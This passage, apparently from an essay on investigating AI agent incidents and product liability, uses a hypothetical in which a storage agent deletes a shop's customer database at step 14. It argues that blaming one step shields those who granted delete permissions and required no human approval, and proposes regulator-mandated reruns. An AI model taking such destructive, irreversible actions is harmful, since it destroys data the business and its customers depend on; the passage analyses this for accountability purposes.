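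The opposing worry is that an explanation naming one faulty step protects the people who designed and deployed the agent. Suppose the storage agent deletes the shop's customer database, and investigators conclude that the agent chose the wrong command at step 14. A replay confirms that another command would have saved the data. But the data would also have survived if the shop had not given the agent permission to delete databases, or if the developer had required a person's approval. The command, the permission and the lack of an approval requirement all pass the but-for test. The usual replay holds the permissions and the approval process fixed, so it can't identify them as causes. The agent can't pay compensation or redesign itself, so if the investigation stops at step 14, nobody is held responsible.

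Companies may also prefer explanations in which the user is at fault, because under the product liability directive the injured person's fault can reduce or cancel the company's liability, but a third party's fault cannot.

This worry is justified for reports that name a single step, but it is not a good reason to give up causal analysis. An investigator can rerun the incident without the permission to delete, or with an approval step, as easily as with a different command at step 14. Deciding which alternative designs to test is harder, because some change, such as not using an agent at all, would have prevented almost any incident. Bob and the manufacturer had the same dispute, and the company under investigation should not be the only one to choose the options. A regulator could require the final report to include the result of a rerun with at least one permission removed or one safeguard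 added, alongside any step that the report blames.
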